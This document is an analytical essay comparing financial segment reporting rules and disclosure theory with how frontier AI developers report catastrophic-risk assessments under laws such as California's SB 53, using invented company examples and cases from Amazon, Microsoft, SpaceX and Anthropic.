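# Lessons from financial segment reporting for mandatory disclosure of frontier AI risks

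## What is segment reporting, and what do AI developers report?

Segment reporting requires a public company to publish results for its separate lines of business as well as for the company as a whole. The United States has had an accounting standard for it since 1976. The rules give managers considerable discretion over how to divide the company into segments, and accounting researchers have studied for decades how companies use that discretion.

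Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published documents about the catastrophic risks of those models, at first voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have since written parts of this reporting into law. Like companies that report by segment, AI developers largely decide for themselves how to divide up what they report, so the long record of segment reporting may help predict how they will behave. One large difference is that segment reports serve a company's investors, while reports on AI risk concern harm to people outside the company.

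### What a total can hide

Take an invented company with three units.

| Unit | Revenue ($m) | Profit or loss ($m) | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tools | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Bicycles | 300 | −30 | −10% |
| Dental equipment | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A reader who has only the consolidated total in the bottom row will see a sound, unremarkable business. That total doesn't show that bicycles lose $30 million a year, or that dental equipment earns more than the other two units combined.

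Shareholders would like to see the other rows. The company would earn $130 million without the bicycle unit, assuming the other units did not take on any of its costs, so shareholders might press management to sell or close it. They could also make better forecasts. The *Segment Disclosures Survey Report* from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, lists growth prospects, profitability and degree of risk among the things that differ between units but are combined in a total. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards, similarly writes in *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023) that investors and lenders use segment data to understand performance and assess future cash flows.

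Rivals also want the figures, because learning that a company earns a 45% margin on dental equipment gives them a good reason to enter that market. In *It's Time to Implement Segment Disclosures*, Bunce (1999), a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, warned companies that segment data could also affect their negotiations with customers, suppliers and unions. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wants to know whether the published segments match the way the company really runs. Bunce told companies that the SEC might compare their segments with their websites and with analysts' reports.

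Management therefore has at least two motives for hiding the separate rows. One is to avoid proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because rivals learn from what it discloses, as in the case of the dental unit. The other is to hide agency cost, the loss to owners when managers serve themselves. A chief executive who paid too much for the bicycle maker may keep funding it, and will not welcome the questions that a published loss would bring. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring*, cite several studies suggesting that conglomerates do move funds between their segments inefficiently.

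The usual way to hide a row is aggregation, which means combining several units, models or results into one reported item. Suppose the company merges bicycles and dental equipment into a segment called "health and leisure". The new segment has revenue of $500 million and a profit of $60 million, a margin of 12%, compared with 8% for garden tools. Every published figure is true, but the report no longer shows the loss or the high margin. An outsider who later learns that the units were combined cannot tell from this alone whether management wanted to hide the high margin from rivals or the loss from shareholders. Aggregation also has a legitimate use, which is to avoid lengthy reporting on near-identical units. US rules permit it only for similar units, but how similar they must be is a matter of judgement.

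### From SFAS 14 to SFAS 131

The FASB's first segment standard, SFAS 14 of 1976, required companies to report figures by "industry segment". The SEC's *Segment Reporting*, a notice of rule changes, describes this as a part of the company that sold a product or service, or a group of related ones, mainly to outside customers for a profit. The word "industry" was the weak point because, as Berger and Hann recount, managers of diversified companies could define one very broad industry and put everything in it. The magazine CFO cites an FASB study of almost 7,000 public companies, about 75% of which said they operated in a single industry segment between 1985 and 1991. Many of them no doubt did, so the figure doesn't measure evasion. After years of lobbying by unhappy analysts, the FASB issued a replacement, SFAS 131, in June 1997.

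SFAS 131 is based on the management approach, under which a company's external reports follow the divisions and figures that its top management uses. The chief operating decision maker (CODM) is the person or group that allocates resources among the units, and the CODM's internal reports determine the segments. Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting* quotes two of the FASB's reasons for the change. Investors who see a company "through the eyes of management" can better predict what management will do, and the figures should cost little to publish because they already exist. Supporters of the standard often cite IBM, which went from reporting one segment to seven.

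Companies objected to the FASB's draft, which would have required some of them to report as many as 25 segments. The board received 220 comment letters. "Mostly, we heard concerns about competitive harm," said Liz Fender, the FASB's project manager, in the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB and Canadians* (1997). In response, the board added size thresholds and relaxed the conditions for aggregating segments. But it rejected a blanket exemption for information that a company believed harmful, because it saw no workable way to grant one without also letting companies withhold segment information. Others criticized SFAS 131 because it does not define segment profit. Each company may publish whatever measure its CODM uses, so two firms in the same industry can report figures that are hard to compare. Berger and Hann note that one of the FASB's seven members dissented mainly because of such problems.

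Most of the world outside the United States uses standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). According to the IASB's *Segment Reporting*, the board issued IFRS 8, its counterpart to SFAS 131, in November 2006 to narrow the differences from the US rules, with effect from January 2009. The US standard has been called ASC 280 since 2009, when the FASB reorganised its rules into a single code. The FASB's 2023 update required more detail about segment expenses but did not change how companies identify and aggregate their segments. Companies therefore still largely have the freedom they had in 1997 to define their segments.

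### The documents in which AI developers describe risk

The oldest of the current documents is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, while California law uses the term "frontier AI framework". According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), each framework sets thresholds of dangerous capability, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what happens if it has. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to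 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They differ in how they define their risk tiers, how often they require tests, and whether the remedies they promise include deleting a model or only pausing its development.

A few developers now keep an additional document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. It still bases its approach on the Preparedness Framework.

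A framework sets out what a developer will do, while a system card, also called a model card, reports what it did for a particular model. The developer publishes the card with the model and describes the model's tests, capabilities and safeguards in it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a "transparency report" on each new frontier model, and they can use a system card to do this. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

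Risk reports are newer and less standard. In a risk report, the developer describes the danger that remains from its models after safeguards and argues that it is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a chapter on their timing, contents, redactions and external review. These reports matter most for internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, including before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public had no system card to read during that time. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

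Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes safety incidents, security breaches, near misses and intelligence about threats. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for reports from developers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, point out that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harms from systems already in use. It excludes near misses inside a laboratory.

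Some reports are not public. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES receives these summaries and incident reports through a confidential portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts them from public-records requests.

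### The comparison as a claim to be tested

The claim is that an AI developer reporting on risk is in much the same position as a company reporting on its segments, and will therefore use its freedom in similar ways. Kolt and colleagues already treat finance, along with aviation and healthcare, as a model for AI reporting. But they focus on what good reporting would look like, while the claim here is about what developers will do when good reporting is against their interest.

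Both kinds of company know far more about themselves than their readers do. The chief executive in the example knows the exact size of the bicycle loss. An AI developer knows the results of tests it ran but did not publish. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) see this imbalance as the reason policymakers cannot judge the risks of internal deployment.

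Both also choose the unit of reporting. A developer can report on one model, a family of models or everything it runs, and it can give a separate result for each danger or a single overall judgement. Delaney and colleagues find that the laws leave developers "significant discretion" over the contents of reports on internal use. Researchers also define "internally deployed model" differently. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to any model that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. Other researchers restrict it to models that only the developer can use. Two honest developers with different definitions could therefore report on quite different sets of models. SFAS 14 had roughly the same problem with the term "industry".

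In both fields, companies often object that disclosure would help their competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could reveal its research strategy by disclosing how it divides its computing power, or could alert rivals to a new training run long before release. They propose giving the public a high-level summary and the regulator the details. In accounting terms, the public summary is a form of aggregation. SB 53 is more generous to AI developers on this point than the FASB was to companies in 1997. It lets a developer redact trade secrets from its published documents, provided that it describes the character of the redaction and justifies it, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

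Investors and rivals both read segment reports, and their interests conflict. A report on AI risk may reach regulators, customers, rivals and people who want to misuse the model. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their defences against malicious insiders only in a confidential annex, since a public description could show people how to get around them. Companies can't use that argument to withhold a business segment's losses. AI developers can sometimes correctly cite security as a reason to withhold information, but this makes it harder to tell why a given fact is missing.

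The comparison depends on whom the reports serve. An investor who dislikes a segment report can sell the shares, and managers notice when the price falls. The people at risk under SB 53 can't apply that pressure. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially, through a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Investors may still care about such an event because it could ruin the company, but they would bear only part of the loss. Proprietary cost applies to AI almost unchanged, but the agency motive has to be adapted, from managers who hide poor decisions from the owners to developers who hide poor safety decisions from the people at risk.

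SFAS 131 also requires a company to reconcile its segment figures with the consolidated total, so a reader can at least see how much lies outside the segments. AI risk has no such total, so a reader of a developer's system cards cannot calculate how much the developer left out.

If the comparison with segment reporting holds, we would expect AI developers to combine or blur results that would help a rival or invite criticism if reported separately. We would also expect mandatory reporting to reveal facts that voluntary reporting did not. If developers instead publish embarrassing results freely and mostly withhold details that would help an attacker, the evidence from accounting is a poor guide to AI.

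## How can a company hide a business line and still follow the rules?

ASC 280 sets out a procedure for deciding which businesses a company must report separately, rather than a list of them. KPMG's *Segment reporting (post ASU 2023-07)* (2025) divides this procedure into four steps: identify the chief operating decision maker (CODM), identify and aggregate the operating segments, determine which of them are reportable, and disclose the required information about each reportable segment. Every step calls for judgement by management, so a company can often keep a business out of view through a few defensible choices.

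Take another invented company, this time with five units.

| Unit | Revenue ($m) | Profit or loss ($m) | Assets ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 620 | 250 | 500 |
| Cloud | 210 | 60 | 380 |
| Devices | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Models | 60 | −80 | 60 |
| Labs | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| All units | 1,000 | 230 | 1,000 |

The company also spends $30 million on its head office, which it doesn't charge to any unit, so its consolidated profit is $200 million. The units sell nothing to each other, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Models sells access to AI models. It owns few assets because it runs the models in Cloud's data centres and bears a share of the centres' cost. Its own costs are $140 million, with $40 million spent on serving customers and $100 million on training and research. Management would rather not publish the $80 million loss.

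### Who the CODM is, and what the CODM reads

The CODM can be a chief executive, a chief operating officer or a committee. In the FASB's example for its 2023 amendment, a software company's CODM is a senior executive committee that includes the chief executive, chief operating officer and chief financial officer. The choice matters because people at different levels of a company tend to read reports at different levels of detail. A chief operating officer might receive monthly results for all five units, while a committee above her receives results for three divisions. Since the amendment, companies must publish the CODM's title and explain how the CODM uses the reported profit figure, but management still decides who fits the description.

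Management then identifies the operating segments. According to Deloitte's *Segments*, an operating segment is a unit that may earn revenue and incur expenses, whose results the CODM regularly reviews to allocate resources, and for which separate financial information exists. Because of the review requirement, even a very large business is not an operating segment if the CODM only sees its results combined with other results.

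Suppose the CODM receives results for Cloud and Models as one unit called "Cloud and AI". The company now has four operating segments, and its annual report shows that this one lost $20 million on revenue of $270 million. Readers can't tell that Models lost $80 million or that Cloud earned a 29% margin. Some will probably conclude that the cloud business is in trouble.

The company may have a good reason to combine Models and Cloud. Models depends on Cloud's machines, many customers may buy from both, and a chief executive could sensibly make one person responsible for their joint result. Deloitte suggests looking at the organisational structure as well as the reports the CODM receives, especially at who reports directly to the CODM. If Models has its own head who answers to the chief executive and negotiates her own budget, a combined report is much harder to defend.

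### Aggregation and the size tests

If the CODM does receive separate results, the company may still aggregate Cloud and Models, but only if the two have similar economic characteristics, which usually means that management expects similar long-term margins. They must also be alike in their products, production processes, types of customer, methods of distribution and, where it applies, regulation. Cloud earns 29 cents on each dollar of revenue and Models loses $1.33. Management could say that Models is young and its margins will converge with Cloud's, but an auditor would want grounds for that.

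These conditions apply only to units the company has already identified as separate operating segments. The company can avoid them by combining Cloud and Models one step earlier, in the CODM's reports. The contents of those internal reports therefore matter more than the FASB's 1997 aggregation rules.

The size tests come next. An operating segment is reportable if it passes any one of them:

- **Revenue:** its revenue, including sales to other segments, is at least 10% of the combined revenue of all operating segments.
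- **Profit or loss:** its profit or loss, ignoring the sign, is at least 10% of either the combined profit of the profitable segments or the combined loss of the loss-making ones, whichever is larger.
- **Assets:** its assets are at least 10% of the combined assets of all operating segments.

With the five units reported separately to the CODM, the revenue threshold is $100 million. Ads and Cloud meet it, but Devices and Models don't. For the second test, the profitable units earned $320 million and the others lost $90 million, so the threshold is 10% of the larger figure, or $32 million. Models meets this threshold with its $80 million loss. It fails the revenue and asset tests, so the company has to report it only because it loses so much money.

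The reportable segments must also bring in at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers. If they don't, management has to report more segments, including some that failed all three tests. Here Ads, Cloud and Models bring in 89%, so Devices and Labs can be combined under "all other". That category has a published revenue of $110 million, and its profit is zero because Devices' $10 million profit offsets Labs' $10 million loss. Management may report either unit separately if it thinks readers would find that useful, but it doesn't have to.

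All these thresholds are percentages, so the amount a company can leave out grows with the company's size. A group with $300 billion in revenue could put a business with $29 billion in sales into "all other" if the business's profit or loss and its assets were also small enough.

### Choosing a profit measure and placing the shared costs

The tests use the company's own measure of segment profit, and the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose the CODM judges the units on gross profit, which leaves out training and research. Models now has revenue of $60 million, costs of $40 million and a gross profit of $20 million. The gross profits of Ads, Cloud and Devices can't be lower than their profits in the table, so the threshold is at least $34 million. Models fails all three tests, and its results go into "all other".

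The FASB limits this by requiring a company whose CODM uses several measures of profit to publish at least the one closest to the principles behind its consolidated accounts. The company may then add others. If the CODM also relied on operating profit, the company would therefore have to report it, and the loss would be visible again. But the rule depends on which measures the CODM uses to judge the units, and outsiders cannot check that.

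Management can also hide a business line more subtly through how it allocates shared costs. A company includes a shared cost in a segment's result only if the CODM's own measure includes it, and any allocation must be on a "reasonable basis". Suppose management decides that half of Models' training and research benefits the whole company, and moves $50 million of the cost to the head office. Models' loss falls to $30 million, just under the $32 million threshold. The company no longer has to report Models separately, although it spends the same amount on the same work. If Models was reportable the year before, it stays reportable only if management judges it to be of "continuing significance".

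The table shows what readers would see in three versions of the same year.

| Published item | All units separate: revenue / profit ($m) | Cloud and Models combined: revenue / profit ($m) | Half of training and research moved to head office: revenue / profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 620 / 250 | 620 / 250 | 620 / 250 |
| Cloud | 210 / 60 | (combined) | 210 / 60 |
| Models | 60 / −80 | (combined) | (in "all other") |
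| Cloud and AI | (none) | 270 / −20 | (none) |
| All other | 110 / 0 | 110 / 0 | 170 / −30 |
| Head office | −30 | −30 | −80 |
| Consolidated | 1,000 / 200 | 1,000 / 200 | 1,000 / 200 |

Finally, the company must reconcile its segment figures with the consolidated totals, and identify and describe any significant item that makes up the difference. This gives readers some protection against the third version, where head-office costs have jumped from $30 million to $80 million and an attentive analyst should ask why. Since 2023, companies have also had to explain significant changes in how they allocate expenses. The FASB did not require them to describe the allocation method every year, because investors had told it that the descriptions would become boilerplate.

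Reconciliation does not reveal when a company has combined a profitable business and a failing one in a single segment, such as "Cloud and AI". The company has not moved any costs and every line adds up, so a reader has no reason to suspect that one of the businesses is failing.

### Botosan's dissent

*FASB Publishes New Segment Expense Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* (Lugo, 2023) describes the 2023 amendment as the biggest change to segment expense disclosure in 25 years. Under the amendment's central "significant expense principle", a company must disclose each significant category of expense that it regularly provides to the CODM and includes in the segment's reported profit. It must also give a figure for "other segment items", which is what remains after subtracting the listed expenses and the profit from revenue, and describe what that figure contains.

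Christine Botosan, an academic, was the only one of the FASB's seven members to vote against the amendment. Investors had asked in 2016 for companies to divide themselves into more segments, but the amendment didn't change the rules on how they do this. She also thought companies could easily get around the new rule on expenses.

She described two ways to do it. A company could remove the expenses it wanted to keep private from the reports that go to the CODM. Or it could keep the reports as they were and publish a profit measure that includes fewer costs. If the invented company published gross profit, it would not have to disclose the $100 million that Models spends on training and research, even if the CODM saw that figure every month. Botosan regarded this as the easier way, since management would lose little or none of its own information. She feared that some companies would switch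 to a narrower measure for this reason and end up disclosing less than before the amendment.

Her concern about edited reports came partly from what the FASB had heard. Some companies and audit firms had told it that companies would probably review their CODM reports when they first applied the rule, and stakeholders acknowledged that some might edit them to get the result they preferred. About half of the companies that the FASB's staff consulted also said the principle would not lead them to disclose any additional expenses. These comments show what companies thought they could do before the rule took effect, but not how many went on to edit their reports or avoid disclosing more expenses.

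Botosan would have required companies to disclose every expense item that they regularly provide to the CODM, whether or not it was significant and whichever profit measure they published. That would have removed the advantage of switching to gross profit. But her rule would still have depended on what the CODM receives, so it would have given companies a stronger reason to take items out of the CODM's report. A chief executive who stops receiving the figures for Models will manage Models less well, and this is probably the main safeguard in the management approach. The safeguard is weak if the CODM can get the same figures informally, for instance by asking the finance director.

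Botosan also wanted companies to reconcile the new expense figures with the consolidated accounts. The board's majority decided against it, partly because internal expense categories often don't match the lines in the public accounts. Investors had told the board they could manage without a reconciliation by comparing the figures themselves and asking management about the differences. Botosan replied that this only moved the work to people with less information.

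### Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006, but until 2015 it reported only two segments, North America and International, and counted sales from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), as "other". In April 2015 it reported AWS as a separate segment, with quarterly sales of about $1.57 billion and an operating profit of $265 million. Many investors had assumed that the business made little or no money, and Amazon's share price rose by about 14% the next day. AWS had been in the same position as Models, except that it was a success. It made up only about 7% of Amazon's sales that quarter, too little to pass the revenue test, but its profit was easily large enough to pass the second test.

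Microsoft kept the size of its cloud business, Azure, less visible for longer. It published Azure's growth rate every quarter, which investors watched closely, but not its quarterly sales. An accurate growth rate still leaves out scale, since a business that grows by 40% may have added $400 million or $40 billion. Nellis reports for Reuters that on 2 September 2026 Microsoft disclosed Azure sales of $29.4 billion for its latest quarter and $101.9 billion for the year to June. Investors could then compare Azure directly with AWS, which had sales of $42.2 billion in its latest quarter, and with Google's cloud business, which had $24.8 billion.

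A company could leave out quarterly sales for a business with annual sales of $100 billion because the size tests apply only to operating segments. Azure was one part of a larger segment, so the tests never applied to it. ASC 280 separately requires companies to report revenue for each group of similar products or services, but management decides what belongs in each group.

On the same day, Microsoft went from three segments to two. "Agents and Infra" contains its cloud services, AI software and older business software, while "Devices and Consumer" contains Windows, Xbox and advertising. Investors gained a sales figure for Azure but will see profit for only two segments instead of three. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said that AI was "blurring the boundaries between our products". If Microsoft's top management really does run these businesses together, two segments is correct under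 ASC 280, but a company that wanted to hide the profitability of its AI products could give the same explanation.

Even the new Azure figure depends on which sales Microsoft counts as Azure. It moved some sales of GitHub, its code-hosting service, out of Azure and into a group with its Microsoft 365 cloud software. This slightly lowered its Azure forecast but didn't change its forecast for the whole company.

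SpaceX shows both the value of a segment report and its limits. The company merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, in February 2026 and filed to sell shares to the public in May. Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO* gives its results for 2025 by segment:

| Segment | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit or loss ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.39 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
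| Space | 4.09 | −0.66 | 3.83 |
| AI | 3.20 | −6.35 | 12.73 |
| Whole company | 18.67 | −2.59 | 20.74 |

The total alone shows only that SpaceX made an operating loss of $2.59 billion. The segments show that the AI business lost well over twice that amount, while the rest of the company made a profit of almost $3.8 billion. AI took 61% of the capital spending and produced 17% of the revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment lost another $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million.

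But these results cover more than xAI's work on AI models. Tunguz (2026), an investor who analysed the filing, says the segment consists of advertising on the social network X, subscriptions, and xAI's computing infrastructure. The rest of the segment lost more than $6.35 billion in 2025 if X made money, and less if X lost money. Constellation Research calls the whole segment "xAI", which shows how easily a reader can forget that it includes X.

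The mixture may soon become harder to interpret. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic, a competitor, is paying xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, under agreements that run through 2029 but can be ended by either side with 90 days' notice. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the AI segment's revenue in early 2026. If SpaceX counts the money in this segment, the segment's result could improve greatly without xAI's own models earning anything more.

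SpaceX also shows how much the choice of profit measure matters. Tunguz reports that the company had adjusted EBITDA of $6.6 billion in 2025. It made an operating loss of $2.59 billion that year. Adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation, among other costs, and depreciation is a large part of the cost for a business that spends heavily on data centres.

### Revenue from companies that the seller part-owns

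A segment can also combine different kinds of customer. On 7 June 2026, Hera Hyeonseo Lee, a doctoral candidate in sociology, petitioned the SEC to address one such case. In *Petition for Rulemaking*, Lee (2026) describes a circular arrangement in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer, partly by giving it credits for the company's own cloud services. The developer uses the credits to train its models, and the cloud company records that use as revenue. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

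Lee wants cloud companies to disclose what share of their cloud revenue comes from businesses in which they hold shares, debt or convertible instruments. To exempt ordinary investments, the requirement would apply only above set thresholds for revenue and size of holding. Lee points out that companies already report their investment gains on a separate line. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts responded within hours. But Amazon includes its revenue from Anthropic in the AWS segment without reporting it separately.

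According to Lee, Anthropic spent $1.35 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 rate comes to about $3.5 billion a year, less than 3% of the $128.7 billion in 2025 sales that Nellis reports for AWS. Anthropic therefore could not have accounted for much of AWS's sales, though it could have accounted for a larger share of their growth. ASC 280's rule on major customers applies only to those that provide at least 10% of the whole company's revenue.

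The amounts are rising quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. Spending even a modest share of that each year would make Lee's question more pressing than it was in 2025. However, anyone may petition the SEC, and the SEC does not have to write a rule in response.

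Investors in Anthropic face a similar problem. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and more than 40% of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of the same three companies. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each company or how much it pays each one. An investor who worries that one partner might withdraw or start to favour its own models cannot tell how much revenue depends on that partner.

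Strauss and O'Reilly also want Anthropic to publish how many tokens its models process, along with its revenue and cost per token. A token is the small unit of text or other data by which Anthropic bills most usage. They compare this with the SEC's rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost under common definitions. The management approach would not produce comparable token figures even if every developer applied it honestly.

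### Where discretion ends and concealment begins

Nothing in these cases proves that a company broke the rules. Lee says each step of the circuit complies with current law. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all chose segments that made some of their businesses hard to see, but ASC 280 requires companies to divide their business into segments, and a segment can be unhelpful without being unlawful.

An SEC filing does not certify that a company chose its segments well. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. SEC staff do question companies about their segments, and EY (2024) noted that segments were a particular focus of staff reviews for that year. But a question is not a finding against the company, which may answer by explaining how it runs its business.

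To prove concealment, an investigator has to show that the published segments differ from how management actually runs the company. Most of the evidence is inside the company, in budgets, board papers, bonus plans and reports to the CODM. In 2013 the SEC accused the truck maker PACCAR of failing to report its parts business separately from its truck sales, and PACCAR settled without admitting or denying the charge.

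The invented company could be following the rules or breaking them. If its chief executive judges Cloud and Models by their joint result, the company can report them together. If she receives a monthly report that shows Models losing $80 million and uses it to set the unit's budget, the company cannot combine them unless the two units are similar enough to aggregate. In both cases the annual report shows a loss of $20 million on revenue of $270 million.

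## When reporting is voluntary, who stays silent?

ASC 280 requires the invented company to publish at least something about Cloud and Models. Economists have also studied what companies reveal when no rule requires them to publish anything, as was the case for AI developers when they wrote the first safety frameworks. The theory begins with an argument that companies never gain by staying silent, and most of the later work explains why they stay silent anyway.

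### Why silence should not pay

Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. Its managers know the number, but investors don't. The managers want the highest possible share price, and they can either publish the true number or say nothing.

Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If every company stays silent, investors pay the average, 50, for each one. Any company worth more than 50 would then gain by publishing its value, and one worth 80 would gain 30. Once those companies publish, the silent ones are worth between 0 and 50, so investors pay only 25 for them. Companies worth between 25 and 50 now publish too, the price of a silent company falls to 12.5, and so on until every company worth more than nothing has a reason to publish.

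When readers treat silence as bad news, everyone except those with the worst news discloses. Economists call this unraveling. The argument goes back to *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who may report or conceal each one but can't misreport any. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any data the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Milgrom mentions a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another example.

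The result depends on strong conditions. Communication must be free, and the buyer must notice when the salesman leaves something out. The salesman must also be unable to lie, perhaps because the buyer can try the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If AI developers met these conditions, a law requiring them to publish safety results would add very little, because developers with good results would publish them voluntarily and readers would assume the worst about the rest.

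### When disclosure is costly

Smith, in the Stanford teaching notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, credits Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) with adding a cost of disclosure. This may be the cost of having someone verify the information or a proprietary cost.

Let the cost be *c*, the same for every company. Good companies still have the most to gain from publishing, so there will be some threshold *T* above which companies publish and below which they don't. A company worth exactly *T* must be indifferent between the two. If it publishes, investors value it at *T* − *c*. If it stays silent, investors know only that it is worth something between 0 and *T*, so they pay the average, *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives:

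*T* − *c* = *T*/2, and so *T* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs 10, the lowest 20% of companies, those worth less than 20, stay silent. If it costs 30, the lowest 60% stay silent. Once the cost reaches 50, no company gains by publishing, because even one worth 100 would be left with no more than the average.

Investors in this model value silent companies correctly on average. When publishing costs 10, they pay 10 for a silent company, which is what silent companies are worth on average. A company worth 15 knows that investors undervalue it, but it stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 5. Silence is also a much weaker sign of trouble than in the original argument. When publishing costs 30, a company worth 55 stays silent although it is better than average.

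Smith points out that companies would be better off if they could promise in advance never to disclose. When disclosure costs 10, a fifth of companies stay silent and are priced at 10. The others are worth 60 on average and keep 50 after the cost, so the average across all companies is 42. If all of them stayed silent, the average would be 50. Companies that disclose pay to distinguish themselves from worse ones, but investors pay no more on average. The effect on society may be different, because what a company loses to its rivals may benefit the rivals and their customers.

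When the model is applied to AI, the number represents how reassuring a developer's safety results are, with 100 the most reassuring. We would expect developers to publish their best results and withhold the middling ones along with the bad. We would also expect them to withhold more when rivals would learn more from the disclosure. A description of how a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research could reveal a lot to rivals, whereas a score on a standard safety test reveals little about how the developer built its model. A developer could therefore withhold even quite good news about internal deployment.

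### When there may be nothing to disclose

A company with bad news may also stay silent when disclosure is free, if outsiders aren't sure that it has anything to disclose. An uninformed company can't prove that it is uninformed, so an informed company with bad news can pass for one. Dye made this argument in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

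Let *u* be the share of companies that are uninformed. All of them are silent, and they are worth 50 on average. Among the informed companies, those below a threshold *T* stay silent, and they are worth *T*/2 on average. Investors can't tell these two groups apart, so they pay the average of both, weighted by size. The informed company at the threshold must again be indifferent, so its value equals that price:

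*T* = [50*u* + (1 − *u*)(*T*/100)(*T*/2)] ÷ [*u* + (1 − *u*)(*T*/100)]

If half of companies are informed, this simplifies to *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, whose positive solution is about 41. If 90% are informed, it becomes 9*T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, and the threshold falls to about 24. The general solution for this example is *T* = 100√*u* ÷ (1 + √*u*). The table applies it to 1,000 companies.

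| Share of companies that are informed | Threshold | Silent because uninformed | Silent because hiding bad news | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 100 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

Even in the last row, where only ten companies are uninformed, some of the other ninety can hide bad news by staying silent. But a reader can be fairly sure that a silent company in that row is hiding bad news, while most silent companies in the top row have nothing to disclose. In this model, the disclosure threshold is always below the average, so a company that has above-average news always discloses it. With a disclosure cost, some above-average news can stay hidden.

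Smith doubts that this argument explains why companies withhold segment results, because investors know that companies have the figures in their internal accounts. He thinks it fits drug companies better, since investors often don't know whether a clinical trial has produced a result yet. AI safety tests are more like clinical trials, because if a system card contains no result for a test, an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer ran it.

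Developers can therefore probably hide bad results most easily on tests they could plausibly have skipped, such as new or expensive ones. A missing result is much more suspicious on a test that every developer is known to run. A list of the tests a developer ran, even without the results, would remove much of the doubt about whether it ran a given test.

A developer can also choose to stay uninformed. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the theory, notes that a company can gain by committing in advance not to learn something, because it then won't be tempted to pay to disclose it later. The chief executive in the previous section would manage Models less well after he or she stopped receiving its figures. But a developer that skips a safety test may still be able to train and sell its model, so it loses less by staying uninformed.

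Jung and Kwon also consider what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Suppose half of companies are informed, and outsiders discover that a silent company is worth at most 50. All the numbers in the example halve, so the threshold for publishing drops from 41.4 to 20.7. A company worth 30 would have stayed silent before, but now it gains by publishing because its news is less bad than investors fear. If AI developers behave the same way, they will sometimes publish old test results soon after an outside researcher or a journalist reports a problem, and the timing would be a sign that they already had the results.

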